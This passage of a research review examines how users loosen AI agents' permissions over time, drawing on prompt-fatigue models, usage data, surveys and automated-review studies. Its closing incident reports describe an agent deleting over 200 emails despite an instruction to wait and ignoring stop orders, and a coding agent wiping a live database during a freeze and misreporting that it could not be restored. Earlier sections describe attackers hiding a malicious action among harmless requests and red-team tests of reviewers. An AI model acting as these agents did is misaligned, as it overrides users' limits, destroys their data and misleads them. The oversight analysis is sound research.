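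These are records of code review, not an experiment on permission prompts, and the reviewers may have been learning that the agents' work was good. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the user catches them. This distinguishes learning from declining attention, because a person who has correctly learned to trust an agent should still refuse an obviously dangerous request. Anthropic's test used this method, and most of its testers failed.

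If attention is limited, asking about everything can be less safe than asking about some things. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled this with an imaginary reviewer who becomes less reliable as requests accumulate. The probability that the reviewer catches a dangerous action after ℓ requests is

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

where *C* is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before getting tired. If *C* is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests, half of those around the 50th, and only one in five from the 65th onwards.

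Turan applied the model to 125 possible actions by a coding agent, many of them deliberately hard to judge. A guard program gave each action a risk score, sent the riskier ones to the reviewer and let the rest through. With *C* at 25, the best policy was to send 64% of the actions for review, which let 42% of the dangerous ones through. When the guard sent every action for review, 57% of the dangerous ones got through because the reviewer was tired for most of them.

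In Turan's simulation, an attacker can exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones. If the guard refers most routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions are enough to give the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. If the guard refers only about a quarter of routine actions, the attacker must send about 100 harmless actions before the reviewer begins to tire.

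As Turan makes clear, these figures are calculated from an assumed formula, not measured in people. The formula also optimistically assumes that a fresh reviewer catches everything, whereas Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions. Showing such reviewers fewer prompts would prevent further decline, but they would still miss most dangerous commands, so the content of the prompts may matter more than their number.

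### What the prompt says and when it appears

Many permission prompts give the user little information to judge by. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found 31 in which the user had approved an uninformative prompt. Such prompts show the command but not what it will do to the files.

Hossain and colleagues tested whether better information would help. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies the raw invoice data into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the user can't see the problem without knowing what the agent did earlier.

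In one experiment, 80 volunteers were divided equally among four versions of a permission prompt. Each person judged 12 requests, half of which broke the restriction stated in the scenario. People who saw a conventional prompt with a short description approved 55% of the requests that broke the restriction. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43%. Adding the original restriction and a full log of the agent's earlier steps reduced it to 33%. The last version contained the same facts as the log but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect just above the buttons. People who saw that version approved 24%.

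The linked version's improvement over the log could easily be due to chance. The larger drop, from 55% to 33%, came from showing people the restriction and the log together, so the experiment can't show how much the reminder of the restriction helped by itself. That reminder would be worth testing separately, because a prompt that repeats the user's own earlier words is a soft commitment. Hossain and colleagues' participants were enforcing a restriction from a scenario, and people might respond differently to one they had written themselves.

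The extra information took time to read. The median decision took 16 seconds with the conventional prompt, 39 with the log and 33 with the linked version. People also approved slightly fewer safe requests, 86% with the linked version compared with 92% with the conventional prompt. Half a minute may be reasonable for sending a file to an auditor, but few users would spend that long on every action, and a tired user might stop reading the explanation.

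The timing of a check matters too. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that carry out long tasks and show the user the result only at the end. One early error can spoil everything that follows. In the study's image-editing task, the agent had a 91% chance of getting each of 12 steps right, so it had only a 32% chance of getting them all right. Users who wait until the end must often search the whole record for the first mistake and then have the agent redo the rest. Checking every step avoids this but may save the user little work compared with doing the task alone.

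Zhou and colleagues wrote a program that chooses when to ask the user for a check, with the aim of minimising the user's expected total time. In their test, 48 people each supervised simulated agents both with checks along the way and with only a single check at the end. The intermediate checks reduced the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, and 81% of the participants preferred them. Nearly all of the benefit came from catching early errors, which cut the time by about 29%. When the error came late, the extra checks made the task slightly longer.

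The experiment studied mistakes in carrying out a task, which participants could always correct. But permission limits often concern actions that the user can't undo, such as sending a private document to the wrong person. An efficient schedule of checks doesn't help once the document is sent, so the check has to come before the action, even if the agent is usually right. Zhou and colleagues suggest studying mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, which their time-saving model doesn't include.

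The model also lets an agent earn more freedom. Each confirmed success can raise the estimate of the agent's accuracy, which reduces how often the user has to check its work. A user could in principle adopt such a rule in advance, so that supervision would relax based on the agent's record rather than the user's mood at the time. The experiment didn't test this, because the simulated agents' accuracy stayed fixed. Success at routine work would also be weak evidence of how an agent would handle rare attacks.

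### Turning past choices into rules

If people won't write firm rules, software could infer them. Wu and colleagues built a system that predicts whether a user would allow an assistant to share a piece of data. It gives a language model the user's earlier decisions, facts about the user such as age and how much they value privacy, and the choices of people with similar histories. The system predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly, and 94.4% on the roughly one quarter of requests where it was most confident.

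The first figure is less impressive than it seems because about 69% of the decisions in the data were to share, so a program that always said yes would be right 69% of the time. With no record of a user's earlier decisions, the system was right only 66.9% of the time, although it did refuse some requests that an automatic yes would have allowed. A record of one to four earlier queries raised its accuracy to 77.7%. With the full record, it still allowed about 15% of the sharing that users had said they never wanted. It was right on only 59% of decisions about payment details.

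Wu and colleagues trained and scored the system only on "always" and "never" answers, leaving out the one-time answers, which made up more than half of the total. The accuracy figures therefore describe requests on which people had already made up their minds. Predictions would save users more effort on requests they were undecided about, but those requests have no firm answer to check a prediction against.

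A system that accurately predicts users' decisions can also repeat their mistakes. Some of Wu and colleagues' scenarios included data that the task didn't need. Participants agreed to share it about 78% of the time when they mistakenly thought it was necessary, but only about 38% of the time when they recognised that it wasn't. A system that learned from the first group's choices would keep sharing unnecessary data because of their misunderstanding.

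The risk is greater if the software learns from approvals of individual prompts. The people who wrote rules in Yan's study approved two-thirds of the overreach they saw, and a program that treated those approvals as preferences would infer that they wanted more of it. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, and recommend that permission systems not treat them as stable preferences. Wu and colleagues' system partly avoids this problem because it learns from what people said should always or never happen.

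In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built a system for comparing ways of involving users in permissions and tested six designs in three scenarios. One design turns the user's answer to a single request into a broader rule. Yan notes that, in the tests, a rule that suited one case didn't always suit a later one. For example, a user who lets an assistant reply to a plumber may not want it to accept every tradesman's quote.

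Brigham and colleagues used three kinds of simulated user, so their results don't show what real people would approve. They found that user input could greatly strengthen privacy and security, but that designs had to allow for user fatigue, and that none of the six designs was best in every situation. A design that generalises from one answer can turn a single exception into a standing permission, which is a clear risk for someone trying to keep a limit. It could also turn a single refusal into a lasting "never", which might suit users who dislike writing rules but know what they don't want when they see it.

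## Usage records: do permissions widen over time?

The experiments on permission prompts were too short to show whether people widen an agent's permissions over months. Companies that run agents keep records over such periods, but most of what they have published is about programmers using coding agents. It shows which permissions people gave, but not which ones they had meant to withhold.

### From the first session to the 750th

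The fullest record is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

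These figures come from the product's usage data. Anthropic took the interactive sessions of people who signed up after 19 September 2025, sorted them by how experienced the user was with the product, and drew a smoothed line through the rates. Anthropic thinks the gradual rise in auto-approval suggests "a steady accumulation of trust".

The line doesn't follow a fixed group of people, though, because everyone who signed up contributes early sessions and only the heaviest users contribute a 750th. The study came out five months after the earliest sign-ups, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Some of them probably ran several agents at once, which is hard while approving every command, and they may have turned on auto-approval in their first week.

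Suppose a quarter of new users are heavy users who auto-approve half their sessions from the start, while everyone else auto-approves 10%. The average among new users is then 0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × 10 = 20%. If heavy users make up three-quarters of the people who reach session 750, the average there is 0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 10 = 40%, which is twice as high even though no user has changed their behaviour.

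Users seem to differ a lot. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that the autonomy they gave their agents varied much more between developers than between kinds of work. A fairer curve would include only accounts that reached 750 sessions and compare their latest sessions with their first 50.

Even that curve would reflect other changes as well as experience, because a person's 750th session comes months after their first. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that fixing broken code fell from 33% of Claude Code sessions in October 2025 to 19% in April 2026, while running and configuring software grew from 14% to 21%. Among agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models, humans were less involved in complex tasks, with some involvement in 67% of actions compared with 87% on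 the simplest tasks. Someone who moves on to bigger jobs might therefore auto-approve more without becoming less careful about a given job.

*Habituation at the Gate*, the study in which code reviewers' approval of agents' changes rose with experience, avoids the selection problem by comparing the earlier and later halves of each reviewer's record. About 52% of its 400 reviewers became more approving, and 28% became less so. People do become more lenient on average, at least when judging finished code, but many become stricter.

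The study's main reason for favouring habituation over learning as the explanation is that comments per review fell by 22%. Its argument is that reviewers who had only learned to trust the agents would still inspect the code as closely. That is doubtful, because better code leaves less to comment on, and a sensible reviewer checks work less closely when it comes from agents with a good record. The study has no measure of code quality, so the fall in comments can't show which explanation is right.

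### Whether interrupting replaces approving

Anthropic's main evidence that experienced users still supervise the agent is that they interrupt it more often. Anthropic argues that these users stop approving each step and instead watch the work and step in when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but part of the rise in interruptions probably comes from users no longer approving each action. A user who approves every action can refuse at the prompt and has little need to interrupt. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with overreach. The most common reason, at 32%, was to give the agent technical context or a correction, and another 17% came when it was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption may also come too late if the user can't undo the action.

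Independent logs show less of a shift. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions that developers had chosen to publish. Over eight months, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote virtually all the code the developer kept grew from under 20% to over 50%. Users interrupted Claude Code in about 4.5% of turns, and that rate stayed stable. They also objected to or corrected the agent's finished work after about 46% of prompts. These trends are measured by calendar date, not by each user's experience, so they don't contradict Anthropic's curve. An influx of new users could hide a rise in interruptions among existing ones.

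### What people leave in their settings

A settings file records permissions that users have granted permanently. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let Claude Code run shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) without asking. Most of these rules were broad. About 5% of users allowed every command, and another 43% allowed anything run through a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers nearly the same. The share of users with such a rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

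Sixty-two percent of users had at some point turned off permission prompts altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions began with prompts off.

The share of users with a rule can rise even if nobody becomes more permissive, because a rule stays on file until someone deletes it. A user who wrote one in March for a single afternoon's work still counts in June. The 25% figure is a better guide to current behaviour, but it describes only one point in time.

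The security company UpGuard (2026) counted permissions in 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had left in public code repositories. Of these files, 14.5% let the agent run any Python program and 22.2% let it delete files without asking. Only 1.1% contained any rule that blocked an action. UpGuard counted project files in January and Anthropic counted users in June, so the difference between UpGuard's 14.5% and Anthropic's 43% doesn't measure growth.

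According to UpGuard, a user can end up with such a broad rule by accepting Claude Code's suggestion. When similar actions keep coming up, Claude Code offers to add a rule that allows them, and that rule may allow a command with any arguments. A user who has approved the same harmless Python script three times can, with one more click, allow the agent to run any Python script.

OpenAI has seen the same habits among users of Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that users frustrated by prompts switch to Full Access, a mode with no sandbox. Within OpenAI, "a sizable minority" allow every command that begins with "python". One settings file always allowed a command that launches Codex with its safeguards off. The paper gives no figures by length of use, so there is no OpenAI curve to compare with Anthropic's.

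### Approving steps and rejecting plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many people click through prompts by reflex. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

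But people have more reasons to reject a plan than a permission prompt. They may want a different approach or realise that they described the job badly, whereas a prompt usually concerns one routine step in a job they have already agreed to. The automated reviewer in Codex doesn't get tired and still approves about 99% of requests, so a human approval rate of 97% isn't proof of carelessness. The test in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command is much better evidence of inattention.

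### Weak resolve, experience or a bad default

Users may widen permissions simply because they never wanted the limits they started with. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, so someone who switched to auto-approval may just have been correcting a default the company chose. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* supports this explanation. Auto-approval contributed to 80 of the 290 reports of mishandled files that the paper analysed, but the paper explains that users accept the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

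Anthropic describes the rise as gradual. If a bad default were the only cause, most people would presumably change the setting early and the curve would soon flatten. Selection could produce a gradual rise, and so could procrastination. People with present bias put off small chores like changing a default, so present bias can keep a limit in place as well as lead people to loosen it.

Learning could also explain the gradual rise, since people who understand the job can apparently hand over more of it and get better results. In Anthropic's expertise study, the agent took about five actions per prompt from a novice and 12 per prompt from an expert. Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for people with intermediate or greater expertise. However, the study measured expertise in the subject, which Claude judged from the transcripts, and someone can use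 Claude Code for months without gaining much of it.

Among Anthropic staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Interventions fell as you would expect if people were responding sensibly to a better tool.

Learning from experience with the agent poorly explains how broad users' rules are, because months of good Python scripts are weak evidence of what the agent would run if a malicious web page tricked it. The settings data also don't show how often users narrow a rule after a bad result.

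Present bias fits the timing of many grants. "Don't ask again" appears when the user wants to get on with something, and clicking it brings immediate relief, while any harm is remote and uncertain. But the click is a failure of resolve only if it goes against something the user wanted beforehand, and none of these records include users' earlier preferences. They are reasonable evidence that people learn and that the old default annoyed them. The case for present bias relies almost entirely on theory and on evidence from other areas.

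### Why a broken rule isn't enough

A log of limits that users wrote down and later reversed would not settle the matter, and Strack and Taubinsky (2021) show why in *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency*. They reconsider a well-known experiment in which about half of the participants chose a healthy snack a week in advance, but only about 20% chose one on the day. Economists often cite this result as a clear case of people giving in to temptation.

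People with consistent preferences could produce a similar pattern. Suppose a person has a 20% chance of feeling stuffed on the day, in which case the unhealthy snack is worth 5 less to them than the healthy one. Otherwise it is worth 1 more. A week ahead, the unhealthy snack's average advantage is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2, so they choose the healthy one. On the day, the 80% of people who don't feel stuffed switch to the unhealthy one.

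The same could happen with an agent. A user decides in January not to allow auto-approval on next month's project, because one project in five involves customer records and a mistake with those would be serious. When the project arrives, it usually doesn't involve customer records, so the user allows auto-approval. Over many projects, this user would appear in the log to break their own rule four times out of five, even though nothing is wrong with their self-control.

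Strack and Taubinsky prove a more general result for choices along a single scale, such as how much of a job to do today, where each person has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it. Data on such choices rule out consistent preferences only if people always reverse their earlier ranking of some pair of options, which researchers rarely observe.

Strack and Taubinsky also show that researchers can detect inconsistency if they can price the options in something whose value to the person doesn't change between the two decisions. Money paid far in the future might work. Researchers could ask users a week ahead, and again when the prompt appears, how much of a payment due next year they would give up to have a permission granted.

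In the earlier example, granting a permission saves 8 units of effort immediately and adds 10 later, with β = 0.7. A week ahead, the user would value the permission at 8 − 10 = −2 in next year's money, so they would have to be paid to accept it. When the prompt appears, they would value it at 8/0.7 − 10, or about 1.4, and would pay to get it. A user who was only learning would name a higher price after good news and a lower one after bad news, but over many decisions the later prices would, on average, equal the earlier ones.

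That assumes users' first expectations were right on average. People who had been too pessimistic about agents would also raise their prices as they gained experience, so the study would work better with people who already know the agent well. The permissions would also have to be equally useful in either week, or deadlines would distort the result.

### When the company changes the limit

The company that provides an agent can also widen its permissions by changing the default. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had never set a default got a notice, and from then on the agent could take most actions without asking them. In late October, Anthropic began extending the change to most of its other Claude apps on those plans. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's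 website, reports that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

For some users, the change narrowed what the agent could do. Automated review suspends any "allow" rule broad enough to run arbitrary code until the user switches to another mode. Users who had been running with prompts off and accepted the new default also gained a check. The change gave the agent more freedom mainly where the user had been cautious or had left the cautious default alone.

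People who had chosen a different default could get a one-time prompt asking whether they wanted to switch. Someone who had deliberately kept manual approval could decline. But the request to loosen the limit came from the company whose agent it restrained, and users could accept just by answering the prompt. Nothing changed for teams whose administrator had pinned the default.

"Never" rules also stayed in force, because Claude Code still checks users' rules before sending an action to the automated reviewer. But hardly any of the files UpGuard examined contained one. Most people relied on a limit that Anthropic had chosen, so Anthropic could replace it.

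Anthropic defends the change by arguing that automated review is at least as safe as the way people actually use prompts. Besides the test with paid testers, it had a model grade the harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review.

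This comparison is weaker than it looks because users chose which mode to work in, and may have kept manual approval for riskier jobs. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged automated-review sessions two and a half times as often as manual-approval sessions, harm would be about equally common in both modes.

Outside companies tested the reviewer against attacks. Anthropic improved it after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, shared attacks that had succeeded. The share of attacks the reviewer missed then fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material that the agents read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with automated review. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded when the models ran without permission checks, so almost all of the protection in that test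 came from the models themselves.

Automated review may be safer than a typical user clicking through prompts, but none of this evidence compares it with a user who has thought about a limit and is trying to keep it. Anthropic still recommends that people check the agent's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to live systems.

OpenAI introduced its version, an automated reviewer, in April 2026 as an alternative to the existing modes. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate its effect with 10,000 actions by Codex within the company. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for 720 of them. The reviewer approved 713 of those and rejected 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the rejections, so the user was interrupted 3 times. Trębacz and colleagues caution that people have misled the reviewer in testing and that it doesn't guarantee security.

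Anthropic's change of default could also help to show why users loosen their settings. If they did so only because the old default annoyed them, people who joined after 14 August should mostly keep the new one. If those users still turn prompts off in a growing share of sessions as they gain experience, annoyance with the old default can't be the reason. Customers on the Enterprise plan kept the old default for longer and could serve as a rough comparison group, though they differ from individual subscribers in other ways.

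Some people widen an agent's permissions for most of their routine work but still check what it says to other people on their behalf. Vorwerck describes Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, who uses automated review for all of his own coding but switches back to approving each action when Claude reviews a colleague's code for him. Evan Magnussen, a manager at the healthcare company Garner Health, set the automated reviewer not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people. Anthropic picked these customers for a promotional article, so they don't show how common such limits are.

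## Interviews and surveys: what users say about their own limits

Usage records don't show what users wanted before they widened an agent's permissions, but researchers can ask users directly. Users can say which limits they want and whether they have noticed themselves failing to keep them, but researchers have to observe their behaviour to find out whether they do.

### Firm lines and fading attention

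Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 about the agents they used, then based a survey on their answers. They recruited 115 people through professional contacts, Reddit and social media, and 107 of them answered the questions about permissions. People with strong opinions about agents may have been more likely to take part.

Of the 107 respondents, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, 58.9% ruled out email and other personal information, and 56.1% ruled out administrator access, which lets a program change almost anything on a computer. Only 23.4% would never allow deletion, though 69.2% were more reluctant to approve it than other requests. One interviewee who was wary of deletions kept backups in order to recover from mistakes.

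Participants described looser habits in daily practice. About a third (33.6%) said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, a figure Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate, and 20.6% approved requests by default. By contrast, 22.4% refused to give blanket permission and preferred to be asked each time.

These figures don't show people breaking their own rules. Salerno and colleagues published only totals, and since 61.7% and 33.6% add up to less than 100%, the people with a firm line on sensitive data could be entirely different people from those who had become less careful. Someone could also give both answers without breaking a rule, since some interviewees gave blanket approval for most things while keeping credentials or sensitive code off limits.

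Programmers also give up little by saying "never" about email, because a coding agent rarely needs it. The same rule would defeat the purpose of a personal assistant meant to sort the inbox. Administrator access is a better test, since programmers sometimes need it to install software. In Yan's experiment, where the assistant's requests were of some use, 17 of the 35 rule-writers approved at least one action they had earlier said the assistant should never take.

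Users may never put many of these limits into their agents' settings. About half of Salerno and colleagues' respondents (50.5%) said they constrain agents in advance, for example through configuration or written instructions. Yet only 1.1% of the settings files that UpGuard examined contained a blocking rule. The two samples differ, and users can keep blocking rules in private files or rely on a sandbox. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that many users keep their "never" limits only in their heads or in instructions the agent has to interpret.

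### What an approval means

Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, based on interviews in which people gave several reasons for clicking "allow" besides wanting the action. One person worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after noticing that the requests were all similar, and also said there were too many to go through. Another often approved requests without much thought because of a deadline. In a log, these approvals look the same as those of someone who read the request and agreed with it.

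Of these, deadline pressure is the closest to present bias, because reading the request takes time now and any harm comes later. Someone who has stopped reading prompts out of habit, by contrast, hasn't decided to loosen anything, so a delay on loosening limits would affect them only if one of their clicks also changed a standing rule.

Some approvals do reflect judgment. In the survey, 57.0% said they were more willing to grant permission when they trusted the tool or its maker from experience or reputation, and 31.8% watched an agent less closely once it had proved reliable. One interviewee, by contrast, had grown more careful after reading "horror stories" about agents.

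People probably overstate how much attention they pay to permissions. In the survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully. When Anthropic's researchers showed paid testers a dangerous command, only 13.6% refused it. The testers were not the people surveyed, and the setting was artificial, but the gap is still a reason to doubt the survey figures.

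A refusal can be ambiguous too. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex while fixing a bug. Codex eventually stopped asking and continued another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether this complied with the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users choose between refusing a single action, such as reading a password file, and ruling out every approach that needs the password.

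### The email that students told the agent to send

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, studied how people feel after an agent has acted for them. Twenty computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech each spent 25 to 30 minutes on five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can execute commands, edit files and send messages. None had used it before. They asked it to find a payment deadline, email a professor, compare internship offers, plan a schedule and check an assignment before submission. The documents were fictional, and the email went out from a test account.

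After each task, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5 on several questions and wrote down what had seemed most confusing or risky. Their wish for the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65 for the email task and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the others. All 20 said the riskiest part of the email task was the lack of a confirmation step.

Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning that the user accepts the quality of the work but wishes the agent hadn't acted without authorisation. They identified it by coding the students' comments and did not measure it on a scale. They asked each student for the most confusing or risky part of the task, so the unanimous answer shows what bothered the students most, but not how much it bothered them.

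Quality may also have mattered more than the label suggests. The email task had a success rating of 3.70, while the other four all scored at least 4.30. One student wanted a review step because they might have wanted to add or leave out context, which is partly a concern about the content.

The task was to draft *and send* the email, so the agent had not overreached. The same student acknowledged having told OpenClaw to send it but still expected it to stop for a review first. Present bias predicts that people will allow something now and regret it soon afterwards. However, surprise explains the result equally well, because the students were following a script and had no way of knowing that this agent would skip the preview. A second email would have been a better test, since the students would have known by then that the agent might send it without a preview.

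Eight of the 20 were also surprised that the agent had saved a schedule file without telling them. This was closer to overreach, though harmless.

The students' unease came from a first encounter with the agent. It might fade after thirty good emails, and Pochampally and colleagues propose a longer study to find out. The user in the plumber story wanted to check every email in the first week but had stopped by the eighth week.

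### Buying things without asking

Consumer surveys suggest that a spending cap alone reassures few people. *Talk to my AI agent* (Wright, Oteh and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 25,590 people in 16 countries for Accenture, a consultancy that advises companies on selling through AI agents. About 74% would let an agent carry out specific instructions, such as reordering a product. Only 32% would let it choose a purchase within limits such as a budget, with the user approving the payment, and 9% would let it complete purchases by itself within set limits.

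Answers depend heavily on the question. In the same survey, 74% said they would rather rely on an AI agent than on their best friend to buy something for them. That figure alone would give a very different impression of how much control people want to give up.

People may object less when an AI restricts their money than when it acts more freely. NORC at the University of Chicago surveyed a nationally representative sample of 4,073 American adults for Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026). Between 56% and 74% said they would be uncomfortable with each of five possible uses of agents. But 62% were comfortable with AI that flags possible fraud and freezes accounts if needed, compared with 35% for a chatbot that can access an account and fix a billing problem. These two questions concerned a financial company's AI and differed in several ways, so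 they only indirectly support letting limits tighten faster than they loosen.

In Britain, the research company Yonder surveyed 5,026 adults in April 2026 for the FCA's *AI Consumer Research*. Thirteen percent said they would give an AI real-time access to their banking and financial data, and 70% said they would not. Of the 769 people who used AI for tasks such as budgeting, 14% gave it continuing access to their data, accounts or software. That is about 2% of the whole sample. This suggests that fewer people had granted access than said they would, perhaps because few products yet offered it.

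A single yes-or-no question also can't show how much a person's limit depends on the purchase. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) studied this in *Preference Is Not Permission* for the research arm of ZOZO, a Japanese online fashion retailer. Fifteen people played shoppers with given tastes and a price ceiling. For each product or hotel, they chose the most they would let an agent do: not buy, ask first or buy automatically. Across 1,110 judgments, the most common answer was to ask first.

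The researchers then changed one detail at a time, such as the price or whether the shopper could return the item, and each kind of change shifted people's answers. When the product information was weak, signs of scarcity made participants more cautious. Present bias would push a real shopper the other way, towards buying the last pair before it sells out. But the participants were calmly judging imaginary purchases and had nothing to lose by waiting, so their answers describe the rule people would endorse in advance, not what they would do at the time.

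Participants' judgments were consistent enough for software to learn. Given 30 to 40 of a person's answers, a simple program predicted the rest with a median score of 0.79 out of 1, though what it learned about clothes didn't carry over to hotels. A user could therefore teach an agent their limits by judging a few dozen examples in one sitting. Salerno and colleagues' warning about fatigue would apply less to those answers than to approvals they click during a busy day.

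### Companies that plan to tighten later

Organisations report widening their agents' permissions too. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% of whom said they now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. The survey appears to come from Illumio, a security company with an interest in the problem, and respondents relied on memory to describe the previous year. Some may have relaxed their rules deliberately after good results.

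But 62% of respondents agreed that they had deployed AI tools before putting the right safeguards in place. Most also thought that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat, yet only a quarter named defining an agent's permissions as one of their two main controls, making it the least-chosen option. Raghu Nandakumara, a vice-president at Illumio, says organisations plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". This is a vendor's opinion, not a survey result, but if he is right, organisations are procrastinating much as O'Donoghue and Rabin's theory predicts.

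Confidence that a limit exists is a poor guide to whether it does. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) covers a survey of 202 IT and security leaders that Enterprise Management Associates conducted for Cequence, another security company. Ninety-four percent were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% had done the work to ensure it.

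### Asking people to predict themselves

A naive user would expect to keep today's limits, while a sophisticated one would expect to loosen them for bad reasons. The developers who admitted becoming less careful were describing their past, and people can admit a lapse but still expect to do better next time. Those who refused blanket permission might have been guarding against their own later carelessness, or they might just have distrusted the agent.

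The controls people ask for are weak evidence of naivety. Of the 20 students, 15 wanted better previews and 13 wanted stronger confirmation prompts, both of which help only if the user keeps reading them. Among the developers, 56.1% wanted finer control over permissions and 57.9% wanted a lasting record of what the agent had done. One wanted to confine agents to selected folders and tools to avoid having to pay constant attention, which shows some awareness that attention lapses. Salerno and colleagues report no requests for a lock on the user's own settings. Not asking for one could also be a sensible choice by people who expect to learn more about their agents and want to stay flexible.

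In the Accenture study, 31 percent of people said that trying low-cost, low-risk purchases would make them more comfortable with autonomous agents. This is the closest these surveys come to a forecast of how people will change their own limits. These respondents foresaw that they might loosen their limits, but they attributed the change to experience. Wright and colleagues treat it as a sign of future demand. The answer doesn't show whether people also expect to loosen limits they would rather keep.

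On the first day, researchers could show users ten permissions and ask which ones the agent *should* have in three months and which ones they *expect* it to have. Someone who says it should have three but expects it to have seven foresees a problem and might welcome a lock. Someone who answers three to both questions but ends up granting seven may have been naive, or may have found the agent better than expected. Asking users at the end which grants they regret would help distinguish these explanations, although people may defend choices they have already made.

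Participants in Allcott and colleagues' phone trial forecast their own use fairly well, but they had years of experience with their phones. Someone setting up a first agent lacks that experience, so people replacing one agent with another would probably give more useful answers.

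## Incidents and product tests: do written limits bind the agent?

Even if a user never gives in and loosens a limit, the agent still has to stay within it. The evidence on this comes from agents themselves, so it doesn't depend on analogies to savings accounts or gyms. It includes several public failures, and in at least one it's hard to tell whether the agent broke a limit or the user never set one.

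### The inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected her main email account to OpenClaw, the open-source agent that the Virginia Tech students also used. She asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). The agent deleted more than 200 emails.

Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots of messages she sent from her phone, pleading with the agent and ordering it to stop. The messages had no effect, and she had to run to the Mac mini that hosted the agent.

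Yue had written her limit as a sentence in the conversation, and apparently no software checked the agent's actions against it. She had tested the agent for weeks on a small "toy" inbox, where it earned her trust. According to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, she believes the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary. If the summary left out her instruction, the agent would have had no reason to wait and would have kept sorting the inbox.

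That is plausible, but it is only Yue's diagnosis. It also doesn't explain why the agent didn't obey her orders to stop, which were too recent for a summary to have replaced. Perhaps it was partway through a batch of deletions and didn't process new messages until it had finished.

Yue's weeks of testing were sensible, but if she is right about compaction, the problem depended on the size of the inbox, and no amount of testing on a small one could have revealed it. The agent's good record on the small inbox led her to trust it with a larger one.

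IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that the agent afterwards apologised and promised not to do it again. A promise in the conversation has the same weakness as the instruction it is meant to reinforce. Yue had asked only for suggestions, so an agent that could read her mail but not change it could have done the whole job.

### The database

A similar failure had already happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, an online programming platform. He had declared a freeze, meaning the agent was to make no further changes without his permission. Lemkin wrote on X that the agent then ran commands that wiped a live database holding records on more than 1,200 executives. It also told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he was able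 to restore it.

Lemkin's freeze, like Yue's instruction, existed only in what he had told the agent. The agent still had access to the live database, so the freeze lasted only as long as the agent complied.

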